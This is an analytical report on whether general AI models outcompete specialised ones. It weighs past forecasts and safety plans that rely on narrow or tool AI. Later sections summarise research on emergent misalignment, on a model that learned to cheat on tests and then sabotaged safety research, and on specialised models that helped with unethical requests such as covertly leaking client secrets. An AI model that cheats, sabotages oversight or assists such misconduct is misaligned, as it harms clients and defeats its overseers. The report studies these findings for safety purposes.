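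*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that require combining scientific knowledge with images and the details of a particular experiment. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%, with the best scoring 29.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%. This suggests that knowing the field was not enough, but it does not show that science training did any harm, because the two groups differ in more than their training.

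A specialised system can also be useful outside its field if it is built on a broad model. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, note that people use programming agents to prepare taxes and organise their notes. Office work takes place in software, and an agent that can write code can operate most software. Such an agent also still has the ordinary language and common sense that the letting agency's system lacks.

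General models also have gaps. The economist Joshua Gans, whose model Econlib summarises, argues that scale raises average quality but leaves surprising errors, so a chatbot may review 19 contracts well and then be confidently wrong about a routine clause in the twentieth. The letting agency can assign a person to handle medical emergencies, but assigning someone to catch errors that could turn up anywhere is much harder.

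Unusual cases also cannot explain results on tests that contain none, such as the finance models' poor scores on FinChain's templated problems.

### Private data and cheap models

A general model cannot learn from documents its developer never sees. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) expresses the limit in a formula:

*L* = (*A*/*p*ᵅ + *G*)/*f*ᵝ + *E*

Here *p* is the amount of general pretraining, *f* is the number of fine-tuning examples from the field, and *G* is the "transfer gap", the part of the problem that general pretraining does not help with. As *p* grows, *A*/*p*ᵅ shrinks towards zero but *G* stays the same. If *A*/*p*ᵅ and *G* are equal today, unlimited general pretraining could remove at most half of the avoidable error, and only more examples from the field could reduce the rest.

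General developers can get some of those examples. Epoch AI notes that they are investing heavily in specialised data, such as simulated tasks for particular industries. They could also commission invented client files like Harvey's. The safest private data is therefore a record of judgements that outsiders can't imitate, like the hypothetical hedge fund's notes.

Cost is a stronger objection, because a small model can be worth buying even if it never tops a leaderboard. Rezaee cites an experiment that removed the language model from three widely cited forecasting systems. The stripped-down systems were far smaller, trained and ran up to a thousand times faster, and forecast as well or better. *The Inevitable End of One-Architecture-Fits-All-Domains in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) adds that better average scores on forecasting tests rarely help people who need forecasts in a particular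 field.

But a company has to build, test and update a separate small model for every task, which is hard to justify unless each task comes up very often. Training small specialised models may also require a large model. *Learn from Weaknesses* used a model with 32 billion parameters to produce training examples for models with 7 or 8 billion.

### Where specialists should hold out

The four causes imply different conditions under which a specialised system should keep its place.

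| Cause | Where specialists should hold out | Case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter lesson | Where the specialist also learns from data, or where a few hand-written rules are enough | AIFS; the packaging program at Mary Kay, while someone maintained it |
| Shared skills | Where the task has little in common with text, mathematics or code, and has plenty of data of its own | AlphaFold |
| Shared cost | Where a good open-weight model exists, or where private data or high volume justifies separate training | Tenet, for as long as Harvey keeps rebuilding it |
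| Edges of a job | Where the job has clear limits, or people handle the unusual cases | Transpara, with radiologists reading the mammograms |

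## What does the record imply for forecasts about specialist systems and general agents?

Long before anyone could buy a general model, forecasters disagreed about whether AI would arrive as many specialist systems or a few general ones. The older forecasts were each partly right, but none described what Harvey and OpenAI now sell to lawyers, which is a general model with a specialised layer (fine-tuning, retrieval or a harness) on top. The record strongly supports the claim that language models built from scratch for one field perform worse than general ones. It is much weaker evidence on whether general agents will make the specialised layer unnecessary, and forecasters in 2026 disagree about this.

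### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system would probably start improving its own design at some point and pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many systems to improve together by sharing what they had learned.

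In *Disappointment in the Future*, from that period, Yudkowsky reprinted a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, many of them wrong. Hanson replied that a proper score needs a probability for each prediction and a rival forecast of the same things. Few of the forecasts below came with probabilities, so their scores are a matter of judgement.

The two men showed their views on specialised knowledge most clearly when they discussed Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended Lenat's argument that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents because no other source was nearly as large or broad.

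Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count, but would contain no knowledge of the real world.

He also ruled out the future that he took Hanson to expect, while admitting that he might have misread him. In that future there is a large population of AIs, each at or above human level in its own field, and none able to do everything. Yudkowsky gave two reasons against it:

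- Human abilities draw on shared mental machinery. An AI that could do biology research as people do it would be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can manufacture toasters can also manufacture light bulbs.
- AI programs with different designs cannot easily pass on what they have learned, so each one would have to do its own learning.

Hanson answered that commercial software makers try much harder than researchers to follow common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence.

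### Drexler's services and the commercial case for narrow AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services instead. Each service does a specific task with bounded resources and time, and delivers a bounded result (Lee, 2021, *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*). A service can be far better than any person at its own task.

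Someone opening a bakery might use one service to compare sites, another to draft the loan application and a third to lay out the kitchen. Each returns its result and stops, and the baker decides what to do next. If no service exists for checking allergy labels, a service that builds other services can make one. This makes the collection comprehensive, since it can grow to cover any task without any one system being a general agent.

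Hanson was sympathetic to Drexler's argument. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias, he compared it with his own long-held view that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that it seldom comes in one huge jump. Drexler was making a similar point about tasks. But a blogger who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times was sceptical of many of the conclusions, while calling the ideas important, in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that agents would outcompete tools.

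*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a short prize essay, makes a commercial case for narrow systems, arguing that a general system takes longer to train and check, answers more slowly and uses far more computing. The essayist offers to bet that 1,000 separate narrow networks will outperform one general system, given equal data and computing and a real business or military goal. The essay also predicts that developers will prove general AI possible and then never bother with it.

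Brookings' *The myth of the monolith* makes a related claim that leading providers have been moving from single general systems to smaller specialised models. But its examples include Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral, which are general models that companies adapt to a field. These two are evidence for a specialised layer on top of general models, not for narrow systems.

### How the older forecasts have done

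| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008: serious AI projects will import Cyc's knowledge | Wrong |
| Hanson, 2008: raw data and the right architecture won't produce human-level AI | Looks mostly wrong |
| Hanson, 2008: groups that share improvements will beat loners who start from scratch | Mostly right |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: an AI that does one broad human job well will be able to learn many | Right for work with text and code |
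| Yudkowsky, 2008: each AI will do its own learning | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one system will pull far ahead within weeks or hours | Has not happened, but he set no date |
| Drexler, 2019: many bounded services will do the work of a general agent | Half right |
| *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*: nobody will bother with general AI | Wrong |

Hanson was right that an AI needs to know a great deal, but wrong about where the knowledge would come from. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson, wrote that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to read ordinary human writing. Another asked, as though the idea were far-fetched, whether an AI would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is almost exactly what developers of language models did.

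The difference in scale helps explain why. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. At 20 tokens each, a generous estimate, that is 20 million tokens, while BloombergGPT trained on about 700 billion.

Yudkowsky's test with meaningless strings now also looks weak as a general argument against learning from symbols. A commenter replied at the time, borrowing an idea from cryptography, that if enough statements link the strings to one another, only one interpretation will fit them all. Language models are fairly good evidence for the commenter's view, since they receive text as arbitrary numbers and learn from the patterns between them.

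Yudkowsky's forecast about learning failed for a reason that Hanson had given. Companies settled on similar designs, so one developer could use another's trained parameters. Harvey built Tenet by downloading what Kimi K3 had already learned and adding to it. Yudkowsky had also described a path on which researchers smoothly raise a system to average human ability without the system improving itself. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree if it happened, but it is close to what happened up to about 2025.

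Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted how general models would arise. Yudkowsky expected generality to come from insight into how intelligence works, and Hanson expected progress to come from accumulating content. Instead, generality came from training on an enormous amount of content. Several companies achieved it at about the same time, so no one system pulled away from the rest.

Drexler's forecast was more accurate about the form AI products would take than about what would supply them. Answering one question in a chatbot and reading a mammogram are both bounded services. But one general model now provides thousands of such services, and its developer also sells it as an agent that works for hours. Drexler also expected AI to speed up AI research through many tools spread across a research organisation, and the latest evidence from Anthropic fits that reasonably well.

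Hanson's forecast looks the worst. Bergal (2019), in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, reports that he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in 2025 and has been checking it against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%.

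In November the group reversed its view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone is multiplying the pace by about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose its AIs over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

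Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's 1.7 is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, and the same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. The forecast depends heavily on this one uncertain estimate, so it could easily move again. But it is also supported by the group's simple extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, mostly without assuming any further speed-up from automation.

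Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out AI research and write papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

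Narayanan and Kapoor set out the implications for specialised products in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept the bitter lesson for AI methods but say it has never been close to true for building products. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, yet still need something like a million lines of code around them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each new version could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this slow learning to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

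Tom Reed takes the argument further. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research will quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI gets good at what it has practised.
2. For most work, no record exists to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, but it holds few step-by-step records of negotiations and how they turned out. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
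3. Simulations cannot fill the gap, because researchers cannot check a simulation of work they don't yet understand, and because customers' preferences only show up when customers choose.
4. Developers must therefore put AI to work in the economy to get the data, which takes time.

An automated researcher might invent an AI that learns any new job in a few days. Reed answers that nobody could tell good learning methods from bad ones without testing them on a varied set of real problems. That seems right about perfecting such a method, but a decent one might be enough to get started.

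Some of the record supports Reed. Hu and colleagues found that practice in mathematics and programming carried over poorly to medicine and law, and two models that roughly tie on benchmarks differed greatly in the work they did for Epoch AI. The experiment by Ritchie and colleagues is evidence against Reed's view, because practice at office work improved a model's programming. The autumn's mathematical proofs don't help settle the question, because both Reed and Kapoor and colleagues expect fast progress on work that a computer can check.

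Reed also predicted in May that developers might take over fields one at a time, and OpenAI released a legal version of its model in September. Opinion has still been moving towards shorter timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Reed credits with an earlier version of the argument, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Lifland and colleagues think an AI that beats experts at nearly everything could follow a superhuman AI researcher within months, while Reed's argument implies a much longer gap. The actual length of the gap would be a fair test of the two views.

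### Can the record supply a base rate?

Forecasters would like a base rate for general models overtaking specialised systems, meaning the share of similar past cases in which this happened. That rate depends on which systems they count.

General models overtook two (22%) of nine well-known specialist systems: AlphaFold, AIFS, Transpara, Waymo, XCON, the older mammogram software, Watson for Oncology, BloombergGPT and o1-ioi. XCON, the older mammogram software and Watson had no strong general model to compete with, so leaving them out gives two of six, or 33%. Adding Med-PaLM 2, Harvey's 2024 system and AlphaProof to those six gives five of nine, or 56%. All three figures are defensible, but the systems are all famous, so they are not a fair sample. Even if the last nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share overtaken would run from about 21% to 86%.

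The five defeats are not independent either, and may be closer to one observation than to five. GPT-4 beat both BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2, and all five happened between 2023 and 2025, when a few companies were improving general models very fast. The systems were also judged by different standards. Med-PaLM 2 lost on exam questions and Harvey's system lost on Harvey's own test, while Transpara counts as a survivor partly because no general model seems to have gone through a screening trial like MASAI.

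Gill's survey, which followed up expert systems from an old catalogue, is still the best model for counting how many specialist systems remain in use. Researchers could repeat it with the 173 radiology products that were on the European register in March 2023, checking in 2028 how many hospitals still use each one and what replaced any that were dropped.

More cases would not remove every difficulty, because the same history usually fits several theories that make different predictions, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. The growth might follow the calendar or the amount of thinking researchers put in, and the two theories make different predictions only if computers start doing the research. Hanson's answer was to trust theories that had already worked on familiar cases. Specialised AI's record has the same problem. All five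 defeats fit the theory that general models catch up everywhere, but they fit equally well with the theory that general models catch up only where the training data is public and the answers are easy to check. The two theories make different predictions about work on a law firm's private files, where there are hardly any results.

It is therefore more useful to ask about three narrower claims than to look for one rate.

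### Specialists built from scratch lose to general models

The evidence for this is strong for language work, although BloombergGPT is the only large, well-documented test. One case would not normally justify much confidence, but BloombergGPT lost to general models by a wide margin, and the cost of general training would hold back any other company that starts from scratch.

Specialist systems for many kinds of data do not need to start from a general language model. AlphaFold, AIFS and Transpara all started without one, and in 2023 small models trained for a single labelling task beat GPT-4 at it. Training 1,000 narrow networks is therefore a reasonable bet for 1,000 fixed tasks with plenty of examples. But the bet assumes that narrow and general models have equal data, and for most office tasks a company has nowhere near enough examples to train a separate network.

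The grade for the claim that general models outperform specialised ones on language tasks should fall if a company trains a model from scratch, mostly on one field's text, and it beats the best general model of the same month on questions no developer has seen. The claim should be extended to other kinds of data if a general model predicts unpublished protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold without calling on a specialised program.

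### A general model with a specialised layer beats the bare model

Specialised models usually beat the general models they were built from, though the evidence for this is moderate. In the cleanest comparison, published by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's legal version of GPT-6.2 Astra beat the ordinary version by 5.8 points. Most of the medical models that Warner and colleagues tested also beat the models they were built from.

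However, the gains are often small, and vendors measured many of them. Some layers made results worse, as when Harvey's harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The two clinical studies of June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, and neither compared a product with its own underlying model.

An outsider could settle much of this by testing one model with and without its specialist layer, in the same week and in several professions, with ordinary web search available to the bare model. Gains of five points or more in most professions would be strong evidence that the layer helps. If most of the gains fell within the margin of error, buyers should assume that a layer adds nothing until its vendor proves otherwise.

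### General agents will make the layer unnecessary

The evidence for this is weak, though people who believe it can cite real examples. Newer general models soon removed most of the need for Medprompt, o1-ioi's selection software and Harvey's early training.

But new layers kept replacing the old ones. Harvey went back to training its own model, and OpenAI sells a legal version of its general model, even though it has more reason than anyone to claim that the general model is enough. The layers that disappeared were mostly ways of getting a model to reason better, which general training can also teach. Layers that hold a firm's past deals, or stop one client's documents from reaching another client's lawyers, serve a different purpose, and an AI that beat every human expert would still need them, as a brilliant new partner would.

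General agents might also build the layer themselves, and some companies in McKinsey's survey have already decided against buying software for that reason. The layer could then survive even if the companies that sell it, such as Harvey, went out of business, and their clients would see little difference.

The grade should rise if a firm cancels its contract for a specialised product because a general agent does the work as well with only the firm's files and ordinary office tools, and no training or software made for the field. One such case would be weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if a general developer withdrew its own legal or medical version because the ordinary model had caught up. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that could happen before 2028, whereas if Reed is right, OpenAI will by then be selling versions for more fields.

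## What does the record imply for safety strategies that rely on narrow AI?

Some safety researchers want developers to keep AI a tool by limiting how far it acts on its own, how many kinds of work it can do, or both. The record on specialised AI weakens plans that rely on buyers choosing narrow systems voluntarily, at least for office and professional work. It leaves plans to impose limits by law mostly intact, though lawmakers would have to account for the fact that most products now sold as specialised are general models with extra training. It has almost no bearing on plans that limit only autonomy.

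### What each plan would limit

The Singularity Institute was a small organisation trying to work out how to give a superhuman AI safe goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that it had overlooked a simpler option, which was to build software that only recommends actions. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always keep the calculation and leave out the action.

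Karnofsky gave IBM's Watson as an example of a system that could work as a tool, since it could display its candidate answers with their scores instead of buzzing in. Watson for Oncology later did roughly this by marking treatments green, orange or red, so it was a tool by his definition. His "tool-AGI" would do the same for any subject. He wanted to limit what AI does but not how much it knows.

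Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a different boundary, forbidding only artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. The chapter *Engineering the future* classes a program that bids in auctions as autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo as capable but narrow. Systems with two of the three properties would be legal but need careful management. A Waymo taxi is one example, because it drives itself very well but can do nothing else.

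In 2026, Aguirre turned this into a policy programme with a series of essays, *A Better Path*. According to the blog Donline (2026), which reposted the launch announcement, its main parts are rules that make developers more responsible as their systems become more autonomous, safety checks that get stricter with capability and risk, and controls on computing power. The essays build on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories range from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade-union federation, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode from the same month, Aguirre argues for tools built for a purpose and kept under meaningful human control.

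*AI Pathways*, a scenario published by the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, describes what might happen if society chose to "scale tools, not agents" and built advanced, controllable systems that are often narrow in scope. Aguirre was one of its 13 contributors. According to the institute, nearly every expert it interviewed preferred this future, at least for the near term. A reader pointed out that only one of 39 people in his own survey had supported banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would leave AGI possible later.

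The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a case for purpose-built systems that depends less on fear of AGI. His main complaint is that general models are unreliable. In a 2025 New York Times essay, he argued that the industry was putting too much money into one-size-fits-all chatbots, and that tools built for a specific problem often work better.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a very different design with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would suggest theories that could explain the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would be as general as a chatbot, able to estimate the chance that a new drug damages the liver or that a bridge design fails, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Its designers would train it to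 explain what people write, whereas chatbots learn to imitate that writing.

Bengio also wants to use it as a guard. For example, if an AI agent proposed to transfer money, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the transfer if that probability were too high. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

| Proposal | Limits autonomy? | Limits generality? | What would bring it about |
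|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool-AGI | Yes | No | Developers' choice, with security measures against reckless ones |
| Aguirre's Tool AI | Only in combination with the other two properties | Only in combination with the other two properties | Law and international agreement |
| Foresight's scenario | Yes | Partly | Left open, as it is a scenario |
| Marcus's purpose-built tools | Not mainly | Yes | Developers and investors changing their priorities |
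| Bengio's Scientist AI | Yes | No | A research programme |

Drexler's proposed Comprehensive AI Services belong near the top of this table because he limited each service's task but not the collection as a whole.

### Can narrow systems compete?

The best-known argument against relying on narrow AI is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, though it is about autonomy rather than narrowness. Branwen gives two reasons to expect autonomous agents to beat tools that people supervise, and the commercial one is that people are slow. Suppose a contract review takes ten hours, two of which a lawyer spends checking the result. Software that did the other eight hours' work instantly would make the job five times faster, but even better software couldn't get it below two hours if the lawyer still checked it. The better the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the lawyer.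 Branwen adds that the human checker may make the results worse. In chess contests where people teamed up with programs, human mistakes increasingly decided the games from about 2007.

His other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also choose just to give advice, so in principle it should always do at least as well as a tool, assuming it has had enough practice to learn when acting doesn't help.

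Commercial practice since 2012 has fit Branwen's view better than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AGI, but the leading developers now sell the same general model as a chatbot and as an agent. He was right that calculating and acting can be separated, because the acting happens in the harness, the software around the model. But this also makes a tool easy to turn into an agent, since anybody who controls the harness can connect the model to email or a bank account. Branwen notes that GPT-3 could already imitate an agent convincingly, although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

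The evidence on human checkers is mixed. In the NOHARM researchers' trial, doctors with AI help did worse than many AI systems did alone, which supports Branwen's view. But no model in Epoch AI's November test did well enough to be used without human checks, so a company would be making a mistake if it removed its checkers from that sort of work in late 2026.

The cases where general systems outperformed specialised ones are not evidence for Branwen's argument that agents outperform tools. BloombergGPT and GPT-4 both answered questions and took no actions, so comparing them could not test that argument. Specialised systems can be either tools or agents. For example, AlphaFold takes no actions and has no general rival, while Waymo's taxis are agents that can only drive.

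### The reply that law would decide

Branwen concedes that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Karnofsky had already answered a version of this argument, writing that if people are tempted to launch agents in a race for power, the remedy is security that stops them. He wrote that a theory of safe goals would not help because reckless people would ignore it.

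Aguirre relies on law throughout. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, says governments would have to stop the companies, and agreements between governments would have to stop the governments. His main lever is computing hardware, which is scarce, expensive and easy to count, whereas software crosses borders at no cost. Chips for AI could carry security features like those that prevent a stolen phone from working. One of his examples is a metered licence:

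1. A regulator issues a code that allows a group of chips to perform a fixed amount of computing.
2. The chips count what they do and stop when they reach the limit.
3. The owner applies for another code, and the regulator can refuse.

If each code covers only a little computing, a regulator can switch off a dangerous model by not renewing its licence. Other features could make chips work only in approved locations, connect only to approved chips, or run below a set speed. The speed limit addresses Branwen's commercial argument, because a company gains less from removing people if the machine has to wait anyway.

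Aguirre also wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that developers pay for damage even if they weren't careless. In an invented example, an agent would save its users $2 million a year more than a supervised tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for it would do better to sell the tool. But a developer worth only $100 million could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $1 million a year and it would do better to sell the agent. Liability therefore works poorly against the largest disasters, which is presumably why Aguirre also wants hard limits on computing.

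Countries would have to agree to those limits. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued in October 2024 that agreeing would be in their interest, because the race to AGI is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either finishes. He reasoned that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A government that thinks it could control AGI would see an ordinary arms race instead. We can't tell from the history of specialised AI which view governments will take.

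Legal limits would, however, change the commercial competition that specialised systems have been losing. If general models improve by 2 points a month, a model that gains 9 points from specialising but starts three months behind the frontier leads for only a month and a half. If a limit on computing power halved that pace, the lead would last six months, and at half a point a month it would last 15. The losses of 2023 to 2025 happened without any such limit, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under one. But a limit on computing power would not stop general models improving, because developers also find better training methods.

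Another part of Aguirre's plan, strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, would hurt specialist companies. He wants the restrictions because users can strip out a model's safeguards once they have its parameters. But Harvey built Tenet on an open-weight model, and BloombergGPT shows how badly a company can do when it starts from scratch. If the law kept models as capable as Kimi K3 private, most specialists would have to rent a model from the large developers they compete with.

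### Can narrow systems deliver the benefits?

Aguirre claims that by giving up AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He points to systems that already beat people at recognising speech and predicting scientific results, and says that medicine needs better tools for existing biologists.

The record supports him on science and engineering problems with measurable targets. AlphaFold, AIFS and Transpara are narrow systems that do useful things people could not do as well or as fast.

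The case for relying on narrow AI is much weaker for open-ended work, such as deciding how to treat a patient whose specialists disagree. Watson for Oncology failed at this kind of work, and today's better systems for it are built on general models. A plan that allowed only narrow systems would give up most of the benefits of AI in such work. This objection applies to Marcus's proposal if he means narrow systems to replace chatbots completely. It applies less to Aguirre's, because he would keep general question-answering systems and general systems up to human level.

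He also suggests combining components, none of them close to AGI, into a system that people can follow and control. The Virtual Lab, which designed antibodies, is a small working example. However, a general model did its planning, so a composite of this kind needs at least one general part.

Tools also perform worse in practice than in tests when people use them badly, as the clinicians in the Kenyan study did. Aguirre wants people to stay deeply involved in important decisions, so the benefits of his plan depend on how well those people use the tools' advice. Better interfaces and training should help, but nobody has shown that they close the gap between tests and practice.

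Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would arrive later, and he regards this as a real loss. He argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a disaster would be permanent. People who are already seriously ill are the obvious exception. How much their loss should count depends on how likely the disaster is, which the record of specialised AI doesn't help us estimate.

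### Are today's specialised systems narrow?

Most of the "specialised" systems that professionals now use are general models with further training, like Tenet. Aguirre's essay proposes lighter rules for more specialised systems. A regulator applying them would have to decide whether Tenet counts as specialised because lawyers buy it or as general because it can write code. Settling that would require testing what a system can do, including outside the field it is sold for.

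Testing a model only in its specialised field would miss both leftover abilities and harmful behaviour that the specialised training causes elsewhere. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an example of the second problem, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

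The controls help explain why. A model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had requested it for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to have depended on the assistant's apparent intention to harm the user. Other researchers later produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including in models with only half a billion parameters.

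A legal-software company that trains a model on good work faces much less risk, since all these experiments used harmful examples. Training on graded tasks carries a subtler risk. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers told a model about possible ways to cheat on programming tests. When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to sabotage safety research in some tests, without being trained to. A company whose marking scheme has loopholes could make its model worse in ways that a legal exam would not reveal. At least in simple cases, the damage takes little training to repair. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

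Specialised models can also be worse at refusing improper requests in their own field. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,635 requests that would break the professional codes of American doctors, American lawyers or the CFA Institute, which sets standards for investment professionals. One request was for advice on leaking a client's secrets to the press without getting caught. Three experts had to agree that each request broke a rule. Two AI judges scored the replies from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

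Of the 19 models, the closed general ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did best. Several legal and financial models did worst, often treating an unethical request as an ordinary client's question. A Chinese legal model suggested using encrypted messages or anonymous email for the leak, and a finance model told an adviser how to present only the good years. Open-weight general models such as Qwen3 and Mixtral also gave weak or partial refusals, so poor results were not limited to specialised models. Two small models that Meta had trained to recognise harmful requests came close to GPT-4o.

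The comparison is better evidence about safety training than about specialisation. Companies like OpenAI put a lot of work into training their models to refuse, while the specialised models came mostly from research groups and several were small. Hui and colleagues did not compare each specialised model with its own base model, so their results cannot show how much safety the fine-tuning removed. Refusing bad requests is also only one kind of safety. Still, a buyer who assumed that a model made for lawyers would know a lawyer's ethics would have been wrong about several of these models.

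### Is a narrow system a safe one?

A truly narrow system can be dangerous too. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that they had switched their drug-discovery software from avoiding toxic molecules to finding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have been harder than designing them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft showed that protein-design programs could redesign known toxins so that some got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The team helped the suppliers fix most of the gap before publishing.

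Neither kind of program can hold a conversation or form a plan. Both are dangerous because of the people who might use them, and limiting generality does not reduce that danger. A narrow agent can also cause an accident very quickly. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, a case Branwen cites to show how hard it is for people to intervene.

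Aguirre acknowledges that narrow tools can be dangerous. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can injure its user but has no aims of its own, and AGI to a pet tiger. Narrowness protects against an AI that resists human control, because a program that can only propose molecules cannot deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer. Societies already have laws for dangerous chemicals and trading firms, and could extend them to cover narrow AI.

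### Making a general model narrower on purpose

A developer can try to get some of the benefits of both narrow and general AI by removing one dangerous subject from a general model. The usual method is to filter the training data. Software scans the text before pretraining and discards passages on, say, biological weapons, so that the model never learns the material. Teaching a finished model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place for anybody who can get past the refusal.

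The most thorough published test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full set. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training these models on the withheld subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

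Anthropic's published result, also from 2025, is more modest. Filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, that removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. In early 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried filtering individual words and word pieces instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

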